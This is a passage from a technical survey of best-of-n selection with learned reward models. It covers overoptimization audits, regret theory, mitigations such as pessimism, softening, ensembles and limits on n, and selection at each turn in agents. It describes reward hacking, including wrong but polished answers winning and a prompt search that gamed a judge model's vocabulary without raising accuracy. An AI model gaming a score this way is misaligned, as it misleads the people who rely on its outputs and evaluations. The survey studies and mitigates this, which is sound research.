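Only the second format caused a clear fall. It put the answer in the user's turn of the conversation, where a chat-based reward model normally receives the question. Gui and colleagues consider this change an important possible cause, though the experiment doesn't isolate it. The second format also left out the question, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the third format left it out too and did little damage. With a Skywork reward model, the second format caused no such fall, and selections were still improving at n = 256.

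A developer could make this mistake when connecting a reward model to a new system. Nothing would crash, and the selected answers' scores would still rise with n, so the developer would notice only by checking whether those answers were correct.

### Is the problem general or confined to poor matches?

For pools of up to a few hundred answers, the evidence suggests that these failures come from weak reward models, or from good ones used in the wrong setting, rather than from a general problem that affects any learned score. In the audit, 59 of 65 pairings had no bad upper tail. With normal input, newer reward models caused no clear loss on mathematics up to n = 256, and the Skywork model brought large gains in the experiments by Schweisthal and colleagues. Wachi and colleagues saw answers get worse as n grew, but they used the Beaver reward model, which also performs poorly on general tests.

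However, a poor match can be hard to recognise in advance. Nemotron is not a small model, and it was trustworthy on the other four tasks by the audit's measure. The match also depends on the base model and even on the layout of the input.

The question is open for much larger pools. The audit stopped at n = 32, the experiment with input formats at 256, and the two GSM8K studies at 512. If a reward model gives its highest score to a wrong answer that appears once in a thousand draws, a pool of 32 contains that answer only 3% of the time, so the audit could easily have missed such a flaw. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* tested pools of up to 60,000 and found that quality fell, but it measured quality with another learned score and used reward models from 2022.

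Best-of-n is also hard to test at large n. A company may have feedback on only one answer per prompt, the one the user saw. That answer provides information about best-of-256 only if it scores high enough to beat 255 others, and few do. Schweisthal and colleagues calculate that feedback on 3,973 prompts then provides about as much information as 25 direct observations. Even with a careful statistical method, their 95% confidence intervals contained the true accuracy only 75% to 90% of the time at n = 256.

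All of these recent studies also used problems with checkable answers, because true quality is easy to measure on them. Developers most need learned scores for advice, essays and conversation, where no such check exists. The results for mathematics may not carry over to these tasks, and selection could go wrong either more or less often. A reward model can't verify whether an essay is insightful by following its steps, but an essay also has no single final answer that one slip can ruin.

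### What the wrong winners look like

The wrong programs that reached the top of the rankings in the audit looked polished. Gui and colleagues found that they were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and typically had three more lines. They were slightly more likely to be valid Python, to define the function the task asked for and to include a description of it. They were also 13 percentage points more likely to come with an explanation outside the code, but worked examples and built-in checks were 13 points less common.

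Careful programmers tend to write code with these features, and some of the features probably correlate with correctness among ordinary programs. Once a reward model has selected for them, they no longer distinguish correct programs from wrong ones. But the comparison can't establish that the features caused the high scores, since longer programs may differ in other ways.

Yu and colleagues give an example from school mathematics. Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, four times as much as David and twice as much as Raymond, and the task is to find the difference between Raymond's and David's amounts. David does 100 pounds and Raymond 200, so the answer is 100. Of 1,000 responses, the one with the highest reward score was a numbered four-step explanation. It correctly gave David's amount as 100 pounds, but then halved that number instead of Sarah's 400 to get Raymond's, and concluded that the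 difference was 50. It also did not follow the requested format. The explanation is fluent and names each quantity before using it, so a reader who skims it could easily miss the error.

Length alone is a bad guide to correctness. Gui and colleagues included a crude scorer based on verbosity as a control, and it had a bad upper tail on all five tasks. None of the 13 learned reward models had one on all five, so they must have measured something besides length.

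Wrong winners can also be short. When Tulu scored MATH-500 answers without their questions, its top 1% were shorter than the rest, contained fewer equations, and were less likely to mark a final answer. With the question present, the top answers were more likely than the rest to mark one. A fixed length penalty would therefore help in some cases and do harm in others.

### Whether accuracy predicts the result

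In the audit, a reward model's accuracy on a benchmark, a standard set of comparisons, was a good predictor of how well it selected answers, because the models that selected badly were also inaccurate. In theory, though, a reward model can be accurate on a benchmark and still select badly.

Gui and colleagues tested this by splitting the prompts for each of the 65 pairings into two halves. They measured the reward model on one half, chose the best n there, and checked on the other half whether it clearly beat n = 32. It did in nine of 130 cases. When one of these nine was compared with one of the others, choosing the case with the lower reward model accuracy was right 97% of the time, and choosing by their own measure of the upper tail was right 98% of the time. With only nine cases, this difference means little. Choosing by the spread of the highest scores, which a developer can compute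 without knowing the correct answers, was worse than guessing.

This result supports testing a reward model on the intended task, with answers from the intended base model, more than it supports choosing one by a general benchmark score. All six reward models with a bad tail on Python programs had an acceptable one on the other four tasks, so an average over the five could easily have hidden the problem. According to Gui and colleagues, two newer benchmarks directly examine how measurements of a reward model relate to the results of using it. RewardBench 2 relates accuracy on several skills to the results of best-of-n and of training, and PPE tests which measurements predict the quality of a language model trained on the reward model.

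Even on a single task, how accurately a scorer ranks pairs of answers doesn't determine how much selection loses at large n. When Tulu was given answers without questions, it ranked 58% of pairs correctly on MATH-500 and 57% on GSM8K. Yet the accuracy of the selected answers fell 6.0 points between the best n and n = 256 on MATH-500, and only 0.2 points on GSM8K.

### Training and prompt search on the same score

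A developer can also use a reward model to train the language model or to search for a better prompt. Both methods can exploit the same mistakes as selection. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* compared best-of-n with reinforcement learning against the same scores. For reinforcement learning, a slightly different formula fitted the gold score:

gain in gold score = d(α − β log d).

Reinforcement learning moved much further from the base model than best-of-n did, as measured by KL divergence, before the gold score peaked. The researchers explain that best-of-n searches close to the base model, so its KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. Each reinforcement learning step starts from the result of the last one, and the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of that movement may be unrelated to the score. They conclude that two methods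 with the same KL divergence may put different amounts of pressure on the reward model.

The two methods looked more alike when the researchers compared them at equal reward-model scores. Reinforcement learning had the lower gold score at first but reached a higher peak. In WebGPT, by contrast, selection did better than reinforcement learning, though it had the advantage of 64 separate browsing attempts. The gold-model researchers also tried penalising KL divergence during training. This had the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

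Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, adds prompt search to the comparison and argues that none of the three methods is always the safest. The argument rests on an example with five possible answers and two faulty scores:

| Answer | Probability under the base model | True quality | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
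| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

A single answer from the base model has an average quality of 0.31. When best-of-n uses score A, which overrates two rare answers, d and e, quality reaches 0.68 at n = 8, drops to 0.35 at n = 64 and approaches 0.10 as n grows further. Wahi represents training by the distribution that best trades off score against KL divergence. Its quality peaks at 0.67 and falls to 0.40 at the strongest setting. Prompt search is represented by a small family of distributions with one adjustable setting, and its quality ends at 0.60. At full strength, it does best of the three methods because no distribution in the family can put nearly all of its weight on e.

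Score B overrates the most common answer, so best-of-n lowers quality immediately, to 0.18 at n = 2 and 0.05 at n = 4. Training also makes the answers worse, and prompt search lowers quality to 0.04. Staying close to the base model does not protect against a mistake that the base model already makes often. The example involves no language model, and real prompts need not behave like the invented family. It shows only that the ranking of the methods can depend on which answers the score misjudges.

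Wahi also describes a case from a production system that looked for defects. After an automatic search changed the system's prompt, a judge model accepted 80.0% of the system's explanations, up from 23.1%. The new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change. A person who reads a prompt may notice such a problem, which is much harder to find in a change to a model's parameters. But a faulty prompt affects every later answer, unlike a single best-of-n selection.

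Developers often combine the methods, which can compound their errors. Suppose the base model gives an overrated answer 0.1% of the time. Best-of-64 returns that answer at most about 6% of the time. If a prompt search using the same score first makes the answer ten times as common, the limit rises to about 47%. If the developer then trains the model on the selected answers, the model may often give the overrated answer even without selection.

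## Ways to limit the harm from an imperfect score

If a reward model sometimes overrates bad answers, a developer can draw fewer answers, follow the scores less closely, or correct the scores before ranking. Theorists disagree about whether choosing n sensibly is enough or best-of-n needs to be replaced.

### Is best-of-n the right rule?

Huang and colleagues judge a selection method by its regret, which is the average true quality of a better model's answers minus that of the answers the method returns. How small the regret can be depends on ε², the reward model's average squared error on the base model's answers, and on a coverage coefficient, C. C is the average, over the better model's answers, of each answer's probability under the better model divided by its probability under the base model. It is 1 if the two models are identical, and large if the better model often gives answers that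 the base model rarely gives.

Huang and colleagues prove that every selection method has cases in which its regret is at least ¼·√(C·ε²). To see where the formula comes from, suppose one base-model answer in 10,000 is brilliant and deserves one point more than its score, while all other scores are correct. Then ε² is 1/10,000. If a better model gives brilliant answers 10% of the time, C is about 100 and √(C·ε²) is about 0.1. The better model gains the same amount from these answers, since it earns one extra point on a tenth of its output. The scores don't distinguish the brilliant answers from the rest, so drawing more candidates doesn't help a program find them.

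For best-of-n, the regret is at most a constant times

R·C·log(R/ε²)/n + √(n·ε²),

where R is the highest possible reward. The first term shrinks as n grows, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a good answer. The second term grows with n. Best-of-n can make any answer at most n times as common, so the average squared error on the answers it returns is at most n·ε², and their average error is at most √(n·ε²). With rewards between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.01, that is 0.08 at n = 64. At n = 10,000 it is 1, which guarantees nothing.

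Even with the best choice of n, best-of-n falls short of the best possible method. In the worst cases, its regret shrinks only in proportion to ε^⅔, whereas the best possible method's regret shrinks in proportion to ε. Ignoring constants, ε = 0.001 gives a regret of 0.01 instead of 0.001. Best-of-n falls short because a developer who raises n to find rarer good answers also makes the selection follow the scores more closely.

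Best-of-n does much better if no answer is more than a moderate number of times as likely under the better model as under the base model. Tasks with right and wrong answers meet this condition. If the base model is right with probability p, the ideal model gives only correct answers, each 1/p times as likely as under the base model. Best-of-n with a well-chosen n is then nearly optimal.

### Pessimism about high scores

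The alternative that Huang and colleagues propose, InferenceTimePessimism, gives n only one of the two jobs and leaves the other to a separate setting, β. It works as follows:

1. Draw n answers from the base model and score them.
2. Weight them as in constrained pessimistic sampling, the remedy for safety hacking: an answer with score r gets max(0, (r − λ)/β), with λ chosen so that the weights average 1.
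3. Draw a second batch. Go through it in order and accept each answer with probability equal to its weight divided by the weight of the highest possible score.
4. Return the first accepted answer. If the program accepts none, return one more draw from the base model.

Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, the first batch scores 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and β is 0.1. Then λ is 0.5 and the weights are 0, 0, 1 and 3. A score of 1 would have weight 5, so in the second batch the program accepts an answer scoring 0.6 with probability 1/5 and one scoring 0.8 with probability 3/5. It rejects anything below 0.5.

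The weights rise linearly with the score, which limits how strongly the program can favour an extreme score. With β = 0.1, no answer can become more than 11 times as common. In the distribution that best trades off score against KL divergence, the weights rise exponentially and could make an answer about 22,000 times as common at the same β. The program would need a similar number of draws to reproduce those weights.

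The regret of InferenceTimePessimism is at most a constant times √(C·ε²) + β·C + ε²/β. Setting β to ε/√C makes all three terms equal, so the method matches the best possible rate. The bound holds for every n above a certain size. Quality can still fall as n grows if it starts out better than the bound guarantees, but it can't fall below the guaranteed level. But a developer seldom knows ε or C, and so has to find β by experiment. The method also needs more draws than best-of-n, on the order of 1/ε rather than 1/ε^⅔.

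The main test compared the method at its best β with best-of-n at n = 8,192. The table shows the percentage increase in accuracy over a single answer from Phi-3-Mini, a small open model, for each of four reward models.

| Task and method | OpenAssistant | Gemma | Llama | Armo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, pessimism | 0.9 | 5.6 | 12.0 | 12.4 |
| GSM8K, best-of-n | −5.6 | 4.1 | 12.1 | 13.1 |
| MATH, pessimism | 3.4 | 18.4 | 41.5 | 26.7 |
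| MATH, best-of-n | 3.3 | 15.4 | 41.7 | 21.7 |

Pessimism prevented the loss with the OpenAssistant model, but its gain there was within the margin of error, so taking a single answer would have done about as well. Many of the other differences were also within the margin of error. The comparison is biased towards pessimism, because Huang and colleagues tuned β but not n. They suspect that the differences are small because all these tasks have right and wrong answers, and their theory predicts that best-of-n does well on such tasks.

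### Judging by win rate instead

Sriraman and Block (also a co-author of the paper by Huang and colleagues) reply that average true quality is often the wrong goal. Reward models learn from comparisons, and developers often evaluate open-ended answers by how often a judge prefers them to another model's answers, so nobody observes a numerical true reward. Multiplying all the scores by ten also changes the squared error, although best-of-n would return the same answers.

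Their analysis therefore uses the win rate against a fresh answer from the base model, and measures the scorer's error as the share of base-model answer pairs it misorders. Ties count as half. By these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | high average true quality | high true win rate |
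| Scorer's error | average squared gap from true quality | share of pairs in the wrong order |
| Distance from the better model | average ratio of probabilities | probability in excess of M times the base model's |
| Best-of-n at its best n | falls short in some cases | optimal up to a logarithmic factor |
| Best-of-n when n is too large | can get worse | can get worse |

The results differ because win rate ignores how much better one answer is than another. Suppose ordinary answers have a true quality between 0.01 and 0.02, and one answer in a thousand has a quality of 1. If a program always returns a top ordinary answer, missing the rare one lowers its average quality by almost a full point. It lowers its win rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point, because a top ordinary answer already beats nearly all the others. The cases where Huang and colleagues find that best-of-n falls short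 involve rare answers of this kind.

For tasks with right and wrong answers, the two goals are equivalent, and both papers find best-of-n nearly optimal. They disagree only about tasks where quality is a matter of degree, such as essays and advice. There is little evidence yet on these tasks, because Sriraman and Block ran no experiments and the main experiments by Huang and colleagues used questions with right and wrong answers. Sriraman and Block point out that in Huang and colleagues' main experiments, a well-tuned best-of-n mostly did better than pessimism, or did as well with fewer draws.

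Their argument also shows why n can be too large. When the scorer compares the answer that best-of-n returns with a fresh one, its error rate is at most n times its rate on ordinary pairs. If it misorders 0.1% of ordinary pairs, the best-of-64 answer scores higher than a fresh one 98.5% of the time, and so is actually better at least 92% of the time. At n = 1,000 the same calculation guarantees nothing. Learned reward models are far less accurate than this. Gui and colleagues examined two closely on MATH-500, and even the more accurate one put a wrong answer above a correct one 19% of the time. For such a model, the guarantee disappears after a few draws.

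Sriraman and Block propose drawing n answers and returning one at random from the top n/M by score, so that larger pools don't do harm. This is a quantilizer with q = 1/M. Once the developer has set M, n can rise freely, because no answer becomes more than about M times as common as it is in the model's own output. With M = 16, a pool of 16 gives ordinary best-of-16, which wins 94.1% of comparisons by score against a single sampled answer. Larger pools raise the win rate to nearly 96.9%.

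They derive the rule by penalising distance from the base model, as Huang and colleagues do, but they penalise only probability in excess of M times the base model's. They also prove that, for any factor, there is a case in which InferenceTimePessimism's shortfall in win rate is at least that many times larger than their rule's. Since M needs tuning just as n does, they expect developers to keep using best-of-n where a fall in quality at large n doesn't matter.

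### Choosing how many answers to draw

The simplest remedy is to find out at what n the answers are best and stop there. A developer with labelled answers can do this cheaply, because one pool of K answers to a prompt gives the result for every n up to K. Sort the pool from the lowest score to the highest. The chance that the best of n random picks is the answer in position j is

(number of ways to choose n − 1 answers from the j − 1 below it) / (number of ways to choose n answers from K).

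Suppose a pool of four answers contains, from lowest to highest score, a wrong answer, two correct ones and another wrong one. Best-of-2 returns them with probabilities 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6, so it is right half the time, the same as a single draw. Best-of-3 is right a quarter of the time, and best-of-4 is never right.

Gui and colleagues turned this into a rule for the 65 pairings of reward model and task in their audit. They used half of each task's prompts to check whether the four highest-scoring answers out of 32 were correct less often than average. If so, they limited n to the value that worked best on that half. Otherwise they left it at 32. On the other half, the rule raised accuracy by an average of 0.85 percentage points (95% interval 0.19 to 1.68) compared with always using 32. Nearly all of this gain came from the six pairings whose highest-scoring answers were correct less often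 than average, where accuracy rose by 9.2 points. The rule does not cover pools larger than 32.

Schweisthal and colleagues need feedback only on the one answer that each user saw to estimate the quality of best-of-n. For each prompt, the program draws extra unlabelled answers from the base model to find the rank u of the answer the user saw. Best-of-n would return an answer at that rank w = n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as often as the base model does. The estimate for the prompt is then

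average predicted quality of the best-of-n answer + w·(actual quality − predicted quality).

The method can use any predictor of quality, because the second term corrects the predictor's errors on average, but a good predictor makes the estimate less noisy. At large n, a few records receive most of the weight. For n = 64, feedback on an answer at the 99th percentile has a weight of 34, compared with 0.08 at the 90th percentile. The method doesn't need access to the model's parameters or to the probabilities of its answers.

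In a simulation with a deliberately bad predictor, the estimate based on the prediction alone was off by 0.37 at n = 256, and none of its 95% intervals contained the true value. The corrected estimate was off by 0.003 on average, and 94% of its intervals contained the true value.

To choose n, Schweisthal and colleagues calculate how much each candidate value improves on a single answer and subtract a margin for uncertainty. Their method then uses the n with the highest remaining improvement, or n = 1 if none is positive. Because the method picks the candidate that looks best, the margin is wide enough to hold for all the candidates at once. With enough data, the chance of doing worse than a single answer is at most a level the developer sets, such as 5%.

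They tested this on GSM8K with the Qwen base model and the OpenAssistant reward model, a pairing for which a large n can lower accuracy. Always using n = 256 often did harm, as did choosing n from the predictor alone. The cautious rule did harm less often than picking the n with the highest corrected estimate. But the guarantee applies only in the limit of many records, and the estimates are less precise at large n, so a developer with little data should be wary of large values of n.

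Yano and colleagues try to do without labels. While their program draws answers to a prompt, it fits two bell curves to the scores and assumes that the curve with the higher mean represents the correct answers. If the curve with the lower mean is wider, wrong answers should eventually produce the highest scores. The program then estimates n*, the number of draws at which the top wrong answer should score as high as the top correct one, by putting the curves' means and standard deviations into the earlier formula. It stops once it has drawn at least n* answers, but never before 32, and returns the one with the highest score. With means 1.5 apart and standard deviations 0.5 apart, it stops after about 90 draws.

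The data contained 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of problem and base model. With a reward model that was especially prone to picking worse answers as more were drawn, stopping early gave higher accuracy than best-of-n in cases where accuracy would have fallen, and it needed far fewer draws. Stopping early brought no gain where accuracy kept rising.

The correct group of answers can't be identified from the scores alone, so the rule depends on the assumption that correct answers score higher on average. Yano and colleagues found that this held for the six reward models they used, all near the top of a recent benchmark. The assumption would fail for a reward model like Starling, which usually scored wrong Python programs above correct ones in the audit by Gui and colleagues. Applying the rule could then mean treating wrong answers as correct and continuing to draw. Yano and colleagues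 also found that the wrong answers' scores were often more spread out, and they take this as evidence that declines are frequent in practice. But a wider spread implies only that a decline occurs at some n, which may be far larger than anyone would use.

### Selecting less sharply

A developer can keep a large pool and choose from it less greedily. Soft best-of-n returns candidate i with probability

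exp(λ·rᵢ) / (exp(λ·r₁) + … + exp(λ·rₙ)).

At λ = 0 the choice is uniformly random, and as λ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-n. For three candidates that score 1, 2 and 4, λ = 1 gives the top one an 84% chance and λ = 0.5 gives it 63%.

Unlike ordinary best-of-n, this rule depends on the scale of the scores. If one answer's score is ten points too high, its weight at λ = 1 is about 22,000 times too large, so softening provides little protection. Converting scores to ranks between 0 and 1 solves this. At λ = 8, the highest-ranked answers then become only about eight times as common, however large the pool.

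Khalaf and colleagues introduce another variant, Best-of-Poisson, which makes n itself random. The program draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs best-of-n with the result. The frequency of answers at rank u changes by the factor

(μu + 1)·exp(μ(u − 1)).

The variant's output distribution is very close to the one that achieves the highest average score for a given KL divergence. When scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the excess KL divergence is at most 0.007 nats. A developer can also adjust the strength of selection smoothly, for example to an average of 2.5 draws. The variant is not a safeguard by itself, because it is nearly optimal only for the score. In the experiments by Khalaf and colleagues, the true quality of its answers also rose and then fell as μ increased.

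The safeguard comes from choosing the setting well, for which they offer a procedure called HedgeTune. It takes a sample of answers with both scores and true quality, and searches for the setting at which a slightly stronger selection would change nothing. For best-of-n, this is where

∫₀¹ Q(u)·(1 + n·log u)·uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0,

with Q(u) the average true quality at rank u. In the 17 × 24 example, with the wrong answer 418 ranked first, the solution is n ≈ 1.72. That rounds to 2, which is indeed the best n. For soft best-of-n, the condition is that rank and true quality have zero covariance among the returned answers. In other words, a developer should increase λ for as long as the higher-ranked of these answers are still the better ones.

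The equation holds at any point where the curve turns, including a minimum, so a developer should also compare its solution with a single draw and with the largest n available.

In one test, Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the score misleading only for the top few per cent, where a higher score meant lower quality. When the top 5% were misleading, soft best-of-n at the best λ had about 10% higher true reward than ordinary best-of-n from about n = 50 onwards. In a second test, the researchers trained small reward models on a larger one's preferences, and in some runs they reversed a quarter of those preferences. Where quality rose and then fell as n grew, soft best-of-n with the right λ reached the peak and stayed there, though ordinary best-of-n reaches the same peak if the developer stops at the right n. Where the reward model was always at odds with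 true quality, the best λ was zero, which means no selection.

Aminian and colleagues derive bounds on the regret of soft best-of-n. They also find that softening helps most when the reward model is poor, and that it loses some of the benefit of a good one.

*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) adapts the softness of selection to each case. It uses only the scores, without labels, to estimate how heavy their upper tail is. It selects almost as sharply as best-of-n when the tail is light, and moves towards pessimistic selection when the tail is heavy. It is open to Yano and colleagues' objection that a heavy tail is harmless, even useful, if it belongs to the correct answers. Gui and colleagues found in their audit that a cruder measure of the spread of top scores failed to identify the reward models that needed a limit on n. They did not test Best-of-Tails itself, because the public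 data lacked the information needed to normalise the scores.

The shape of the softening can matter as much as its strength. The table shows how often each rule, at its best setting, returns a correct answer with the invented reward model A, whose only flaw is that the 1% of answers it scores highest are all wrong. The last three rules choose from a very large pool, and the figure for the pessimistic rule assumes scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

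| Rule | Best setting | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | n = 6 | 93% |
| Soft best-of-n on ranks | λ ≈ 8 | 91% |
| Pessimistic weights | β ≈ 0.13 | 96% |
| Random choice from the top 1/M | M ≈ 2 | 98% |

A random choice from the top half does best because it is no more likely to pick one of the overrated 1% than any other high-scoring answer, whereas the other rules favour them, but best-of-6 needs only six draws. A different pattern of errors could change how the rules rank, and finding any of these settings requires labelled answers.

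On real data, softening and a limit on n gave gains too similar to favour either method. Gui and colleagues applied soft best-of-n on ranks to their 65 pairings and gained 0.68 points on average, compared with 0.85 for the limit on n. On the six bad pairings, softening gained 9.16 points and the limit gained 9.24.

### Correcting the score

Limits on n and softer selection don't change how the answers are ranked. A developer can instead try to lower the scores of answers that the reward model has probably overrated.

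An early approach was to train several reward models and penalize answers on which they disagree. Suppose three models give one answer 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, and another 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6. The first has the higher average, but the second has the higher minimum, so a program that ranks by the minimum returns the second. Coste, Anwar and colleagues found that such ensembles help reduce overoptimization (*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, 2023). *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) showed that they don't eliminate it, because the models can share the same errors. If all three models overrate long answers, their scores agree and the program can't detect the error.

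Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, calculate how much shared errors matter in a simple case. Each question has two possible answers, and m equally reliable models give evidence with bell-shaped errors of standard deviation σ and correlation η. The best combination of the models is right with probability

Φ( √( m / (σ²·(1 + η(m − 1))) ) ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. With σ = 1, one model is right 84% of the time. Four independent models together are right 98% of the time, but with a correlation of 0.5 they are right only 90% of the time, and no number of further models can bring this above 92%. The formula contains the same count of effective votes that Kohli used for panels of judges.

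Yu and colleagues look for unreliable scores in a different way, which they call caution. A reward model is likely to be more accurate on ordinary answers than on strange ones, so the method measures strangeness and subtracts a penalty:

1. Take the reward model's internal state at some layer while it reads an answer.
2. Train a small second network to predict this state, using ordinary answers from the base model.
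3. For each new candidate, measure the squared error of the prediction. It tends to be large for answers unlike those in the training set.
4. Rank the candidates by score − λ·(prediction error).

The training needs prompts and sampled answers but no labels. The developer also needs access to the reward model's internal state, which a company selling scores through an API may not provide. At inference time, the penalty takes about as much computation as the score itself.

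The table shows accuracy with the OpenAssistant reward model and a Llama base model, first at the best n and then at n = 512. The second network learned only from answers to GSM8K training problems.

| Ranking by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| score | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 17.3%, then 1.7% |
| penalty alone | 81.3%, then 80.3% | 13.6%, then 11.9% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |
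| score and penalty | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 18.5%, then 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the combination did better at n = 512 than the score alone did at any n, so caution helped more here than limiting n could have. A version whose second network learned to predict the output of a random network, the usual technique in reinforcement learning, had an accuracy of only 74.9% at n = 512, compared with 81.0% for the original combination at the same strength.

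On the other two sets, ranking by the penalty alone did best. This ranking selects the most typical answer, and adding the reward model's score made the results worse. This fits the suspicion that many errors on those sets were failures of format, since a typical answer is more likely to finish and to state its result as requested. These two results support avoiding strange answers when the reward model is bad, but they are weaker evidence that caution can repair a reward score.

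Caution can't help with mistakes that the base model makes often, because those mistakes aren't unusual. It may also discard a correct but unusual solution. Yu and colleagues criticise InferenceTimePessimism for penalising all unusual answers alike, but their own penalty doesn't distinguish good unusual answers from bad ones either. They prove that caution beats best-of-n in a simplified linear setting, under strong assumptions.

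Wang and colleagues combine several models and use labelled answers to decide how far to trust each one. Each candidate y gets the total

(ω₁ − 1)·log p₁(y) + ω₂·s₂(y) + … + ωₘ·sₘ(y).

Here p₁(y) is the answer's probability under the base model, and each s is either a reward score or the log of the answer's probability under another language model. The program returns the candidate with the highest total, or picks one at random with probability proportional to the exponential of its total. The first term includes a 1 because the candidates were already sampled from the base model.

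Suppose candidate A has log-probability −20 and reward 3, while B has log-probability −12 and reward 2, and the reward's weight is 1. With ω₁ = 1, the base model's probability has no further influence, so A wins. With ω₁ = 1.5, the totals are −7 for A and −4 for B, so B, the more typical answer, wins.

To set the weights, a developer samples several answers to each of a small number of prompts and labels them all. A program starts with every weight at 1 and repeatedly adjusts them to raise the average true quality of the answers the soft rule would return. A weight can become negative, which lets the developer use a reward model that is reliably wrong. For example, Starling ranked a correct program above a wrong one only 39% of the time in the audit, so reversing its scores would raise this to 61%.

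Wang and colleagues tested the method on multiple-choice questions about images, with an artificial reward model that favoured wrong answers at a set rate, and on GSM8K with four language models. They report that calibrating the weights made selection more robust while keeping the benefits of a good score. Their formula suggests that pooling models with similar errors will gain little.

### When a limit on n is enough

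The methods differ in what they require, which often decides the matter before accuracy does.

| Method | Labelled answers | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on n from a test pool | all answers in the pool | none |
| Limit on n from user feedback | one per prompt | extra unlabelled answers |
| Early stopping from scores | none | correct answers score higher on average |
| Random choice from the top 1/M | to choose M | a large pool |
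| InferenceTimePessimism | to choose β | a known maximum score |
| Soft best-of-n with HedgeTune | a calibration sample | none |
| Ensemble | none beyond the training data | several reward models |
| Caution | to choose λ | the reward model's internal state |
| Calibrated pooling | all answers to the calibration prompts | further models and the probabilities of answers |

A developer with enough labelled answers to tune β, λ or M could use those answers to choose n instead. In the comparisons so far, this has usually worked about as well. Choosing n matched soft best-of-n in the audit, reached the same peak in the tests by Khalaf and colleagues, and mostly did about as well as InferenceTimePessimism. It also saves computation, whereas the softer rules usually need more draws.

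A single limit on n for a whole product works less well when the best value varies from prompt to prompt, because it will be too low for some prompts and too high for others. Early stopping and pessimistic selection both adjust to each prompt's scores, but neither can check whether those scores are right.

Limiting n also doesn't improve a bad ranking. For three of the reward models in the audit, Starling, InternLM2-7B and Nemotron, the best n on Python programs was 1, so the limit prevented harm only by eliminating selection. In such cases, the developer has to change the score to gain anything from a pool, and replacing the reward model may help more than correcting it. With the OpenAssistant scores, accuracy in the GSM8K tests by Schweisthal and colleagues peaked and then fell as n grew, whereas a newer Skywork model ranked the answers accurately.

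## Selecting at every step in agents and robots

A discarded text answer has no further effect. Discarding an agent's output is harder because its commands may already have been carried out. An agent is a language model run in a loop. The model writes a command, a program carries it out, and the result is added to the text from which the model writes its next command. Each round is called a turn, and one task can take dozens of turns. A developer can apply best-of-n to whole attempts at a task or to each turn.

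### Finished attempts or single actions

In attempt-level selection, the agent does the whole task n times and a judge picks the best result. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a version in which a language model scores the record of each attempt. Each attempt needs its own copy of the environment, usually an isolated virtual computer called a sandbox, so that the attempts don't interfere with one another. Benchmarks can supply these copies, but *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent working on someone's own laptop has only that laptop.

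Outside a sandbox, selecting among completed attempts comes too late to prevent harm. If each attempt has a 1% chance of emailing a customer's data to the wrong person, the chance that at least one of eight attempts does so is 7.7%. Even a perfect judge would reject that attempt only after the email had been sent.

In turn-level selection, the model proposes n actions from the same point in the task, a selector picks one, and the program carries out only that one. Because the rejected actions never happen, one environment is enough. But the selector has to predict what each action would do, whereas a judge of finished attempts can see the results.

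Judging an attempt can be hard even after seeing what happened. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) examines 180 attempts at 36 computer tasks, each of which the agent sometimes solved and sometimes failed. A judge of the *LLM-as-a-Verifier* kind scored 139 of the 180 attempts between 0.45 and 0.55. Scores this close together can still rank the right attempt first, but a little noise is enough to change which one ranks first.

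A third option would be to try an action, look at the result and return to the earlier state. Zainullina, Golubev and colleagues (2025) explain in *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents* why this often fails even in a sandbox. Tools for saving and restoring a running system can break its background processes, and repeating the same commands in a fresh copy may give different results.

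They tested the other two forms on 50 real software issues, using a learned scorer and a fine-tuned model with 72 billion parameters. The model alone solved 22.8%. Choosing among four actions at each turn raised this to 32.4%, choosing among ten finished attempts raised it to 37.6%, and doing both raised it to 44.1%. Sampling more than eight candidates per turn brought no further gain. The scorer also rated failed attempts higher when it had guided them, which suggests that selection was favoring actions the scorer had overrated.

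### How the limit on harm grows with each turn

For a single choice, best-of-n makes any output at most n times as likely. An agent that selects at every turn gets this factor every time. The probability of a whole sequence of actions is a product with one factor per action, along with factors for the environment's responses, which selection doesn't change. Each action's factor can grow at most n-fold, so a sequence of T actions can become at most nᵀ times as likely. If the base model carries out some harmful sequence with probability ε, then

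P(harmful sequence with selection) ≤ nᵀ · ε.

With n = 8 and ε of one in a million, this limit soon becomes useless:

| Turns | Largest possible increase | Limit on harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 times | 0.0008% |
| 3 | 512 times | 0.05% |
| 6 | 262,144 times | 26% |
| 7 | 2,097,152 times | none |

Attempt-level selection among eight sandboxed attempts keeps the limit for the returned attempt at 0.0008%, however long the task is.

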